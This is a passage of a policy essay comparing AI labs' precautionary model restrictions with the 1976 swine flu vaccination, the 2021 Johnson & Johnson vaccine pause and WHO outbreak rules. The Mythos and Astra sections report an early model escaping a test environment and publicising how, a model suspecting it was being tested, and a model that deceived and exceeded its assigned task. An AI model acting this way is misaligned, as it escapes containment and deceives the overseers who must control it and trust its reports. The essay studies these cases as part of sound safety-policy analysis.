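OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added systems that flag suspicious ones for expert review. One employee quoted by Fortune (2025) said that releasing it without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, praised the decision in *Risky Business* as the kind of precaution that new technologies need. A review, *ChatGPT Agent*, objected that OpenAI's security standard for High models was too vague for outsiders to check whether the company had met it. Both points are fair, because a lab can be right to act even if the public can't tell how much it has done. The next month OpenAI made the same precautionary choice for GPT-5, again without definitive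 evidence.

### What the laboratory trial found

Both companies had relied mostly on written tests, which may not measure what matters in a laboratory. Ho and Berg of the research group Epoch AI raised this doubt soon after the Opus 4 launch in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Anthropic had found no benefit from its model in a 2024 laboratory trial, but only eight people took part and the tasks were basic.

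Much better evidence came in February 2026, when *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reported on 153 people with little laboratory experience. They worked for eight weeks on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had the internet, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off. The listed models include Opus 4 and, towards the end, GPT-5, but not ChatGPT agent.

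Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on most tasks, especially growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. It also got further through the procedures, leading on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

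These results should lower estimates of how dangerous mid-2025 models were. A large gain in writing plans did not lead to a large gain in laboratory work, so labs should give written tests less weight when deciding whether a model is close to the threshold. The alarm over Opus 4 may well have been a false positive.

That still would not make the precaution a mistake. Anthropic had to decide in May 2025, before the trial had started, and the results took another nine months. A lab that waited for the results would have left the model without the extra protection for most of its useful life.

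The trial was also less conclusive than its headline result suggests. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It measured ordinary novices after four hours of AI training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to ask what had gone wrong. A determined attacker might use the models much better, but would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial left out. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

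The low cost of the safeguards matters most. Suppose, with invented figures, that they cost $50m and would halve an expected loss of $100bn if the model could help novices. They would be worth having if the probability that it can is above 0.1%. A disappointing trial might reasonably cut an estimate of that probability from 2% to 0.5%, but the safeguards would still be worth having. The same trial would be a much stronger argument against withdrawing the model, because withdrawal costs far more.

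Anthropic appears to have helped pay for this trial. It said in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that it was co-sponsoring a large laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, alongside the non-profit Sentinel Bio. Hong and colleagues name the same two funders and say that neither had authority over the design. Funding a study that might show a precaution was unnecessary is good practice, though companies that sell AI also benefit from results that make it look less dangerous.

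### Loosening Fable 5's biology filter

By 2026 Anthropic was making the stronger claim, based on its own assessments, that its best model, Fable 5, could give a malicious user significant help with biology that was unavailable anywhere else. It therefore launched the model in June with almost all biology questions blocked. A less capable model answered those questions instead, as with the cybersecurity filter.

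The filter caught doctors, students, and people asking about their symptoms or trying to understand a blood test. On 7 August Anthropic replaced it with a narrower one, which it said reduced these diversions by about 85% in testing. Anthropic therefore later thought most of what the original filter stopped was safe to allow. The broad filter lasted about two months, although nobody could use Fable 5 for almost three weeks of that time.

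Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on them, and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version would still generally stop dangerous requests. These changes made the filter more precise, but Anthropic had not decided that Fable 5 was any less dangerous. Building a more precise filter is often a quicker way to end a broad restriction than proving that the original concern was wrong.

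Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so professional biologists and drug developers still couldn't use Fable 5 for much of their work. This can block useful research. Anthropic's own example is captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A request for help with similar work today could look like an attempt to make a poison. Anthropic said it would give such researchers access through a vetting programme, but until it does, they bear much of the burden of a precaution aimed at other people.

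Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the filter changed at the right speed, because Anthropic wrote the rules, ran the tests, and had a commercial reason to win back frustrated customers. But the original filter was so broad that an 85% reduction seems more likely to be a correction than a dangerous concession.

### Holding back a whole model

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, to selected defenders. Anthropic had much firmer evidence of dangerous capability than it had for Opus 4, because the model could already find and exploit serious software flaws, but nobody knew how much harm a public release would do. Limited access let defenders repair flaws before attackers had the same tool, and let Anthropic learn more about the model in use.

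In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) note that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before using the model more widely inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later. One early version escaped from a restricted test environment and posted details of how it did so on public websites. The model also privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behaviour tests. Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that developers should rely more on releasing models in stages and watching them closely. This is sensible, but it works only if the developer can keep the group of early users small and knows who is in it, a condition that became a source of conflict with the government.

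According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had reached "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its framework. The company slowed development, paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, and voluntarily told the White House. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company believed Astra was Critical, because the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

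The alarm proved correct, and checking it took less than four weeks. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra, with its strongest cyber abilities limited to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of defenders.

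Later that month OpenAI went further and shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. The danger came from the model's own behaviour, so filtering users' requests would not have solved it. OpenAI had seen the behaviour in tests but did not know what harm it would cause in real use. Four weeks earlier it had praised the original Astra for staying within its authorised tasks, which is a good reason to test every new version.

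OpenAI probably gave up a lot by shelving GPT-6.1, since people expected it to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But GPT-6 Astra had only just gone on sale, and OpenAI had released two other GPT-6 models the week before. Customers lost an upgrade rather than a service they were using, which is why stopping a launch is much less disruptive than withdrawing a model.

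### Speed and self-interest

A lab can usually act faster than a government, and more precisely, because it can block one subject and leave the rest alone. The June 2026 order was much less precise. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, building a new classifier against a reported jailbreak took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took another hour or two, although putting it into service could take days.

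Labs also lack some of the information and authority that governments have. Anthropic acknowledges that governments know more than it does about the plans of people who might misuse its models, and no lab can restrict a rival's model.

Competition can also weaken a lab's promises. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's ability to control them. It argued that the world might be less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. That may be true, but every developer can make the same argument about the others. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some work on its models, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were strong enough to carry on. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them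 reason both to look responsible and to keep releasing products.

Self-interest probably has the most influence on which precaution a company chooses. The precautions for Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Fable 5 all allowed the company to launch. That may have been the right choice each time, since a filter was far cheaper than a delay, but a company that earns money from launches will tend to find filters sufficient. The company also interprets its own rules. Anthropic conceded in 2025 that its ASL-3 standard could be read more strictly, but rejected that reading partly because the costs would be out of proportion to the benefits. A critic had already complained, in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, that such policies are voluntary in the United States.

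Whether a model counts as dangerous can depend on what it is compared with. When Anthropic tested Opus 4 for weapons risk, it compared the model with the tools available in 2023, so the spread of equally capable rivals could not lower the measured risk. When it disputed the June 2026 order, it compared Fable 5's output with that of other models on sale that month. A fixed baseline keeps developers from using each other's models to excuse their own, while a current one shows whether an emergency shutdown would deprive attackers of anything they couldn't get elsewhere. But a company that can choose its baseline after a danger is reported will be tempted to pick the one that keeps its product on sale, so it should have to commit to one in advance.

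## The 1976 US swine flu vaccination programme

A vaccination cannot be undone, whereas a developer can loosen a filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 after two months. In the autumn of 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a new strain of flu. The pandemic it feared never came, and officials stopped the programme in December after some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal form of paralysis. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs the decisions from files and interviews. The next health secretary had asked Neustadt, a professor of government at Harvard, and Fineberg, a physician there, to draw lessons from the programme rather than assign blame.

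### From Fort Dix to the White House

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training camp in New Jersey, came down with a respiratory illness. One refused to go into hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Most of the sick had an ordinary strain of flu, but on 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, identified swine flu in the dead man and three others. Scientists believed a related virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Hardly anyone under 50 was likely to have antibodies to swine flu.

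Officials quickly confirmed that the virus could pass between people. Blood tests showed that it had infected more than 200 recruits, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). David Sencer was the CDC's director in 1976, and Donald Millar ran the vaccination programme there. But only 13 soldiers were known to have fallen ill, and searches in nearby towns, at other Army camps and abroad found no other outbreak. Nobody could tell whether the virus had died out or would return in the autumn, and no laboratory test could show how deadly it would be.

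The CDC's committee of outside vaccine experts met on 10 March. Most members put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but kept these figures to themselves because they considered them personal judgements rather than science. They agreed that manufacturers should make a vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it. Russell Alexander, a professor of public health, asked what evidence would make them store the vaccine instead of using it, and a New York Times reporter who was there remembered that nobody answered.

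Three days later Sencer finished a memo recommending a $134m programme to vaccinate the whole country. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs. They had just finished the next season's supply and would soon slaughter the roosters, so they needed a new order within about two weeks. Sencer presented the entire programme as "go or no go" by that deadline and called a pandemic a "strong possibility". When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability, a senior official replied, "Unknown." Mathews then wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year.

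Sencer's memo put the link to the 1918 pandemic, with its death toll, second in its list of facts. The memo therefore does not support Sencer and Millar, who say the CDC had deliberately played down the link and blame the secretary's office for raising fears of another 1918.

President Gerald Ford's staff felt they had little choice. One aide called the memo "a gun to our head", because it would leak if Ford turned it down. On 24 March Ford asked a room of scientists, including the polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, whether anyone objected. Nobody spoke, though one scientist later regretted not saying they should wait until they were sure the threat was real. Alexander had not been invited. That afternoon Ford announced that he would ask Congress for $135m, enough to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

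### Vaccination and suspension

Officials had hoped to start vaccinating in July, but insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, who in turn refused to bottle the vaccine. Congress solved this in August by making the federal government the defendant in any lawsuits. Congress acted only after a deadly outbreak at a veterans' convention in Philadelphia had briefly looked like swine flu. The outbreak was actually a new disease, now called Legionnaires' disease.

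Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three elderly people in Pittsburgh died shortly after being vaccinated at the same clinic, and nine states suspended their programmes. Tests found nothing wrong with the vaccine. Millar explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people in their early seventies die on any given day, so some were bound to die soon after an injection. Neustadt and Fineberg think the CDC should have warned the states and the press about such deaths before the programme began.

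The first report of Guillain-Barré syndrome reached the CDC from Minnesota in November, and the doctor who took the call showed no interest. More cases followed, and the CDC began comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people in eleven states. By 14 December it knew of 54 cases, 30 of them in people vaccinated within the previous month. Two days later Sencer and his advisers recommended a one-month pause, and Ford agreed, but mass vaccination never resumed.

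In January 1977 the CDC's advisers estimated that the vaccine caused one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome for every 100,000 to 200,000 people who received it, and put the risk of death at about one in two million. Among 40 million people, that would mean 200 to 400 extra cases and about 20 deaths. Thirty years later Sencer and Millar accepted that there had apparently been more cases than normal but still considered the cause unclear. The CDC still says the vaccine slightly increased the risk of the syndrome.

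Such a small risk could end the programme because swine flu was not spreading, so almost any side effect outweighed the vaccine's benefit. If the disease had been spreading, its dangers would have far outweighed one extra case of paralysis in 100,000.

### One deadline for two decisions

Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticise Sencer for combining the decision to make the vaccine, which they did not object to, with the decision to inject it. Only the order for vaccine had a two-week deadline. Nobody could receive an injection before the summer, so Ford could have ordered the vaccine, let the states make their plans, and decided in July whether to go ahead. Waiting would have had very little downside and would have allowed four more months to see whether the virus appeared. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open while waiting for such information quasi-option value.

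One White House aide asked the health department about ordering the vaccine first and deciding how to distribute it later. The department replied that air travel would spread the virus too quickly. This was a reason to vaccinate people before an outbreak, but it does not explain why Ford had to commit in March. The deputy budget director remembered the mood as "why decide twice?"

Officials were also improvising, with no standing procedure that would have separated the two decisions. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* notes that before 1976, pandemic planning mostly began only after a new virus had appeared.

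The lack of an explicit probability was most harmful in July. Nobody had found another case of swine flu for months, and Ford asked whether anything had changed. Theodore Cooper, the government's top health official under Mathews, said that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. This was true, but most specialists now thought a pandemic less likely than they had in March. If they had told Ford in March that the chance was 10%, they would have had to give him a lower figure in July.

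Giving numbers would also have made experts estimate the chance that the virus would spread separately from the chance that it would be as deadly as in 1918. Someone who put each at 2% would have estimated the chance of another 1918 at one in 2,500. Doctors at the time disliked giving figures they could not call scientific, and Sencer and Cooper were proud of having refused. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest instead making experts answer Alexander's question about what evidence would change the plan, and what the new plan would be. For example, Sencer could have made vaccination depend on a second outbreak of a stated size.

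Sencer replied that officials had reviewed the programme in June, July and December. But the June review shows why a review needs criteria. Trials had just found that a single dose either failed to protect children or gave many of them sore arms and fevers, so the plan to vaccinate everyone was already failing. Sabin, who had stood beside Ford in March, now argued for storing the vaccine, partly because children had been the main spreaders in earlier pandemics. State officials answered that their plans had gone too far to change, and the advisers voted to carry on.

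### Would stockpiling have worked?

Other countries saw the same evidence and did less. Britain planned to vaccinate people at high risk and kept a small stockpile, and Canada's advisers recommended vaccination for about half the population. This is only weak evidence that the United States overreacted, since many governments could not have afforded an American-style programme.

The CDC objected to stockpiling because it expected the vaccine to reach most people too late for the first wave. Its staff estimated that a pandemic strain would be widespread within two months of the first cases, while vaccinating the country would take two to three months and immunity another two weeks. Supporters of stockpiling thought vaccination would go faster in an emergency. One state health commissioner said six weeks would be enough, and Sabin wanted to train local volunteers who could vaccinate a whole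 area in a day or two. Alexander added that there had usually been more warning of new strains, and that a late campaign could still weaken later waves.

Nobody tested either timetable, but the actual programme would also have been too slow for a fast-spreading virus. The deadly phase of the 1918 pandemic began in August, and by mid-December 1976 only about a fifth of Americans had received the vaccine.

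The 1957 pandemic killed more than 60,000 Americans. On a rough estimate, vaccinating a fifth of the population with a 70% effective vaccine before a similar pandemic would have saved about 8,400 lives. Suppose that stockpiling the vaccine would have saved only half as many because of the delay. Waiting would then have meant about 4,200 more deaths if the virus spread and about 20 fewer if it did not. Counting only deaths, vaccinating in advance was the better choice if the chance of a pandemic was above roughly 0.5%.

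Every expert on the March committee seems to have put the chance higher than that. But the injections did not start until October, and by then the virus had not been seen for months. Suppose there was a 90% chance that a virus capable of causing a pandemic would have reappeared by October.

| Chance of a pandemic in March | Chance by October, with no new outbreak | Better choice in October |
|---|---|---|
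| 2% | 0.2% | Keep the vaccine in storage |
| 5% | 0.5% | Too close to call |
| 20% | 2.4% | Vaccinate |

Experts at opposite ends of the March range should therefore have given Ford opposite advice by October. The figures are crude, and they use a side-effect rate that nobody knew until the winter. A virus as deadly as that of 1918 would have made waiting about eight times as harmful. Counting the paralysis cases, the money and the diversion of staff from other work would favour the stockpile. Measles cases rose that year, and a CDC official blamed the swine flu programme.

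### Judging the decision by its outcome

The officials argue that they made a reasonable choice with the information they had. The virus was new and could pass between people, and flu vaccines had a good safety record. For the first time, they also had enough warning to make a vaccine before a pandemic arrived. In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu researcher who had urged immediate vaccination, still defended that position as the best use of the science available. Sencer and Millar argue that officials responsible for people's lives should do too much rather than too little, but concede that the decision to start vaccinating on the basis of the Fort Dix outbreak deserves serious debate.

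The absence of a pandemic proves very little about whether the programme was a mistake. Critics who judge it by that result overlook that this was the most likely outcome. Even if the chance of a pandemic was 20%, an official who prepared for one would look foolish four times out of five. If the virus had returned that autumn, people would probably have praised Sencer for the same memo, though the guesses behind it would have been no better.

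A fairer test is whether anyone raised the objection at the time. The objection to bundling clearly passes, because Alexander raised it on 10 March and again in a letter to Sencer that spring, and New Jersey's chief epidemiologist, Martin Goldfield, did so on national television on 2 April. The objection about Guillain-Barré syndrome is weaker, because trials with a few thousand volunteers cannot detect a side effect that affects one person in 100,000. But the head of the CDC's monitoring team expected some neurological complications, so officials could have decided beforehand what to do if a rare one appeared.

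By that test, ordering the vaccine in March was sensible, but promising to give it to people was premature. The October decision may have been right, but it is the hardest to defend because nobody worked out whether the March reasoning still held after months without an outbreak.

### What happened to the officials and to public trust

In February 1977 the new administration told Sencer that it would replace him, and he left the CDC that spring. The news broke while he was arguing at a public meeting for the release of some of the suspended vaccine, and many people took his removal as punishment for the programme. Joseph Califano, the new health secretary, said only that he wanted to choose his own director. Sencer later became New York City's health commissioner. Colleagues who agreed with many of Goldfield's objections thought he should not have made them in public. He lost his state post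 in 1977, though his public opposition may not have been the reason.

There is little evidence about how the programme affected trust in the CDC. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists regarded as above suspicion, and that it had now "lost its innocence". Neustadt and Fineberg expected people to accuse the agency of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new. But they thought the effect on the wider public was small, and admitted that nobody had good information about it. Officials studied the lessons of 1976 carefully before the 2009 flu pandemic. *The Challenge of Providing the Public with Actionable Information during a Pandemic* (Gerwin, 2012) found that the public's view of the new vaccine's safety still differed from the government's message, though this could have many causes besides the 1976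 programme.

Califano soon had a similar decision to make. An ordinary strain of flu broke out in a Miami nursing home, and the only vaccine against it was mixed with the swine flu vaccine. He brought in scientists from outside the circle of flu specialists and let the press and the public watch them argue. The next day he released the mixed vaccine for people at high risk and kept the pure swine flu vaccine in storage.

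## The 2021 US pause of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine

In April 2021 the United States was recording nearly 70,000 new Covid-19 cases a day. Unlike in 1976, the pandemic was certain, and the doubt was about one of the vaccines. On 13 April the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medicines, recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's single-dose vaccine because six women, among about 6.8 million recipients, had developed a rare and dangerous kind of blood clot. The pause lasted ten days.

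### What officials knew on 13 April

The FDA had issued an emergency use authorisation for the vaccine on 27 February. Such an authorisation allows people to use a product before full approval if its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. The main trial had about 44,000 participants, too few to measure a side effect that affects a few people in a million. Officials therefore relied on the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which accepts reports from doctors, manufacturers and patients.

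The first report of these clots arrived on 19 March, according to the CDC's *Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) Summary Report April 14, 2021* (2021). Staff were already looking for them because European countries had found similar clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which also uses a modified adenovirus. The six women were aged 18 to 48, and one had died. Each had a clot in the veins that drain the brain and a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help blood to clot. This combination is unusual because people with few platelets tend to bleed rather than clot.

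Although there were only six cases, chance was unlikely to explain them. The CDC estimated that women of about this age had suffered at least three times as many brain clots as normal. That estimate counted all brain clots, and clots with low platelets are rarer, so the real excess was probably larger. Nobody had reported the combination after 182 million doses of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, and European regulators had just concluded that AstraZeneca's vaccine probably caused it. The CDC still did not know who was most at risk or how many cases doctors had missed.

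The matter was urgent because heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make these women worse. Their illness resembled a known reaction to heparin, in which antibodies make platelets clump together, causing clots and using up the platelets. Four of the six women had received the drug. The first symptom was usually a headache, so a doctor who had not heard of the syndrome could easily miss it and then give heparin. The *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) said that the pause was important partly because it would give doctors time to prepare.

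That is a strong reason for warning doctors, but officials could have sent the warning without stopping the vaccine. The pause may have helped by making the warning national news. Even so, the share of patients with the syndrome who died did not fall. Oliver, Wallace and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*, report that five of the 39 patients vaccinated before the pause died (13%), as did three of the 15 vaccinated after it (20%). These numbers are too small to show that treatment failed to improve, and Oliver and colleagues think the worst brain clots progress too fast for treatment to help.

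### Ten days of review

The agencies had only recommended a pause, but many states followed the advice the same day (Fortune, 2021). The CDC's committee of outside vaccine experts met on 14 April and discussed resuming vaccination for everyone, only for people over 50, or only for men (Healio, *CDC advisory group says it needs more info on J&J vaccine*, 2021). Members decided they needed more information and did not vote. By the evening of 15 April, their next meeting had been announced for 23 April (Precision Vaccinations, *Emergency Meeting Scheduled for April 23rd Regarding J&J*, 2021).

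Waiting was almost certain to produce better evidence. People had received about half of all doses in the previous two weeks, and symptoms took one to two weeks to appear, so more cases would emerge even if vaccinations stopped. Officials asked doctors to report suspected cases, widened the search to clots elsewhere in the body, and checked the medical records for each report. By 21 April they had confirmed 15 cases among about 8 million doses, and three of the patients had died. Thirteen of the 15 patients were women under 50. That group had 7 cases per million doses, and women in their thirties had nearly 12.

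The CDC then compared these risks with the benefits of vaccination over one month. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) gives the results per million doses.

| Group | Covid intensive care admissions prevented | Covid deaths prevented | Clotting cases expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 18–49 | 56 | 6 | 7 |
| Women aged 50 and over | 661 | 394 | 1 |
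| Men aged 18–49 | 51 | 6 | 1 |
| Men aged 50 and over | 760 | 471 | 0 |

The vaccine did more good than harm in every group, but the margin was far smaller for younger women. About one in five confirmed clotting cases had been fatal, so the vaccine might cause one or two deaths among younger women for every six it prevented.

These figures compare the vaccine with no vaccine. CDC staff had pointed out on 14 April that many people were really choosing between this vaccine and Pfizer's or Moderna's, and on that comparison a young woman had little reason to accept the extra risk. The best argument for keeping the vaccine available to everyone was that some people could not easily get the others. The Johnson & Johnson vaccine required only one dose and could be kept in an ordinary refrigerator, and most local programmes had been using it for homeless people, people who could not leave home,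 and prisoners.

A second CDC model, covering the whole population for six months, also supported resuming vaccination for all adults. It predicted that this would prevent 586 to 1,435 deaths, with 26 clotting cases. Resuming only for people over 50 would prevent 54 to 257 deaths, with two clotting cases. The difference in deaths prevented is so large partly because vaccinated younger adults infect fewer older people.

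On 23 April the committee voted 10–4 to keep recommending the vaccine for all adults. The four who voted no wanted a stronger warning for younger women. The agencies lifted the pause the same day and added a warning about clots to the vaccine's fact sheets. The number of confirmed cases had more than doubled by then, so the alarm had proved right, but officials could end the pause because they had found out how large the danger was.

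### The later restriction

By the end of August doctors had given about 14 million doses, and the CDC had confirmed 54 clotting cases and eight deaths. Women under 50 now made up only about half of the cases. *Use of COVID-19 Vaccines After Reports of Adverse Events Among Adult Recipients* also records 98 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, the paralysis that had ended the 1976 programme. In December the committee compared the vaccine directly with Pfizer's and Moderna's and voted 15–0 to recommend those two instead, except in special circumstances such as a severe allergy to them.

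The committee could have given younger women similar advice in April. Oliver and colleagues note that vaccines were in limited supply then, but the CDC was expecting about 14 million first doses of the other two vaccines every week, and Johnson & Johnson's vaccine made up less than 5% of all doses given. A warning also protected people less than it seemed to. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey in which 17.5% of 1,845 people who had received the vaccine after the pause said that nobody had told them about the risk.

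### Effects on confidence and vaccination

The pause cut the share of people willing to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine from 49% to 19% within about a week. SurveyMonkey's *Poll* found that willingness fell among men and women of all ages, although nearly all the known blood clot cases were in younger women.

It is harder to establish whether the pause put people off other vaccines. The COVID States Project's *Assessing the impact of the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine use* found no rise in overall reluctance. The project's researchers also re-interviewed 1,143 unvaccinated people a few days into the pause and found their attitudes stable or slightly more favourable, according to Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J&J vaccine pause* (2021). Salmon and colleagues surveyed about 56,000 unvaccinated people and found that the share who were hesitant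 rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and by 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the pause did no harm. Willing people leave the unvaccinated group as they get vaccinated, which pushes up the hesitant share of those who remain, so that share would also have stopped rising if willing people had started to put off their appointments.

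Polls gave contradictory results. In one, 40% said they were more likely to get vaccinated than a month earlier, while in another about half of unvaccinated people said the pause had made them less likely to accept any brand. *COVID-19 vaccination preferences during a pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine administration* found that 61% of unvaccinated people who had heard about the clots wanted no vaccine, compared with 41% of those who had not. But people who already distrusted vaccines may have followed the news about clots more closely.

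Unvaccinated people reacted to the pause very differently depending on whether they trusted the CDC. Among those who distrusted it, 64% told Salmon and colleagues that the pause made them less willing to take Pfizer's or Moderna's vaccine. Among those who trusted it, 22% said they were less willing and 44% said they were more willing.

Critics blamed the pause for the sharp fall in vaccinations that followed. Marginal Revolution's *The Disastrous J&J Pause* (2021) argued that the country had not simply run out of people who wanted the vaccine, because vaccination of younger adults was still speeding up before the pause and then fell along with everyone else's. This is a good point, since at most 30% of adults under 40 had received a dose by mid-April. Kohler's Stanford undergraduate thesis, *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process* (2022), estimated that the pause reduced first doses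 of all brands by 1.2 million a week, resulting in 11 million fewer vaccinated people by mid-June and possibly as many as 500 extra deaths.

Kohler had to model how vaccination would have gone without the pause, and it is difficult to separate the pause's effect from that of other events that spring. Europe offers a better comparison, because some countries paused AstraZeneca's vaccine in March and others did not. Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, found no significant difference in later vaccination between the two groups. People in countries that did not pause also heard about the clots, so the study measures the effect of a pause beyond that of the news. Officials deciding whether to pause need to know this added effect, because people will know about the cases either way. Europeans may have reacted differently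 from Americans, though. PLOS Blogs' *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?* reviewed 12 studies and concluded that the pauses had reduced vaccination little, if at all. That seems the most likely answer for the United States too, but nobody has ruled out a larger effect.

Vague wording probably made people more afraid. A CDC web page mentioned "a small number of reports" of clots without giving the number. In *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, Mishra and Dexter (2024) showed the page's text to two groups of unvaccinated people and asked them to guess the number. 69% of one group and 47% of the other said 100 or more.

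### Whether the pause should have been narrower

Even if the pause had not frightened anyone, it would have delayed doses. At the pace of the previous two weeks, clinics would have given about 2.6 million doses in ten days. At the rates recorded by August, those doses would have caused about ten clotting cases and one or two deaths.

Someone who waits ten extra days for a vaccine loses about a third of a month's protection. On the CDC's one-month figures, that delay would cause about two extra Covid deaths per million women under 50, while the pause would have prevented about one death from clots. Among women over 50, the delay would cause about 130 extra Covid deaths per million, while the pause would have prevented fewer than one death from clots. Even if nine in ten of the older women had immediately found another vaccine, the pause would have caused more deaths among them than it prevented.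 The six-month model predicts a much smaller benefit per dose, and on its figures a pause for older people might have prevented roughly as many deaths as it caused.

A pause only for people under 50 therefore looks better than the one officials chose. Britain and Australia had already limited AstraZeneca's vaccine by age. American officials knew that Covid was far more dangerous to older people. That was enough to justify treating them differently, although officials could reply that they did not yet know who was at risk from the vaccine, and that more than a third of the British patients were men. At the 23 April meeting, one committee member called the number of deaths and intensive care admissions that might have been prevented without the pause "striking" (Pink Sheet's *With J&J's COVID Vaccine Pause Now Lifted*).

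### What kept the pause short

On the first day, the agencies published their reasons, including the number of cases and doses, and took questions from reporters. Anyone could see that the main gaps were a reliable case rate and a list of who was at risk. By contrast, the June 2026 order against Fable 5 came in an unpublished letter with no review date.

The statement also named the committee that would meet the next day to examine the cases. It gave no end date for the pause, which could have continued indefinitely if members had kept asking for more data. Scheduling a second meeting nine days after the first put pressure on staff to finish an analysis and on members to decide. An expiry clause would have been a stronger safeguard, because it would have ended the pause even if the committee had failed to agree.

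Officials could promise such a fast review because the people and systems were already in place. The committee's vaccine safety group had met 30 times since June 2020, and the reporting system was collecting cases before the review began. Creating a panel and agreeing on what counted as a case could easily have taken longer than the pause.

The availability of other vaccines limited the harm of the pause for most Americans, but it also made the pause easier to prolong. South Africa paused the same vaccine and had no others to use, so its programme stopped for two weeks as a new wave of infections was beginning.

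Evidence also kept arriving during the pause, because millions of people had recently received the vaccine. Suspending an AI model ends the supply of new usage logs and can also lock out testers, as it did in June 2026, so a similar review of a model would have to preserve testers' access from the start.

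## How the World Health Organization handles unconfirmed outbreak reports

American officials could review the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in ten days because the necessary people and systems were already in place. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, has a standing procedure for the harder problem of handling a rumoured outbreak in a country whose government may not want to confirm it. The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, set out what a government must report, how fast it must answer questions about a rumour, who may declare an emergency and when the emergency advice expires.

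WHO's member states amended the Regulations in 2024. WHO's *International Health Regulations* lists the new text as current since 19 September 2025 and applicable to 182 of the 196 countries. The United States formally rejected the amendments. South Centre (2025) reports that a few other governments did too, mainly to protect their sovereignty over health security.

### From rumour to notification

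A government has 48 hours to assess an urgent report from inside its borders, and then 24 hours to notify WHO if the event qualifies. A single unexpected case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new subtype of human flu always qualifies. For other events, officials answer the four questions in Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations, which WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) reproduces. They must notify WHO if at least two answers are yes. The table applies the questions to the spring 2026 Ebola outbreak in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC).

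| Question | One reason to answer yes | Ituri, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
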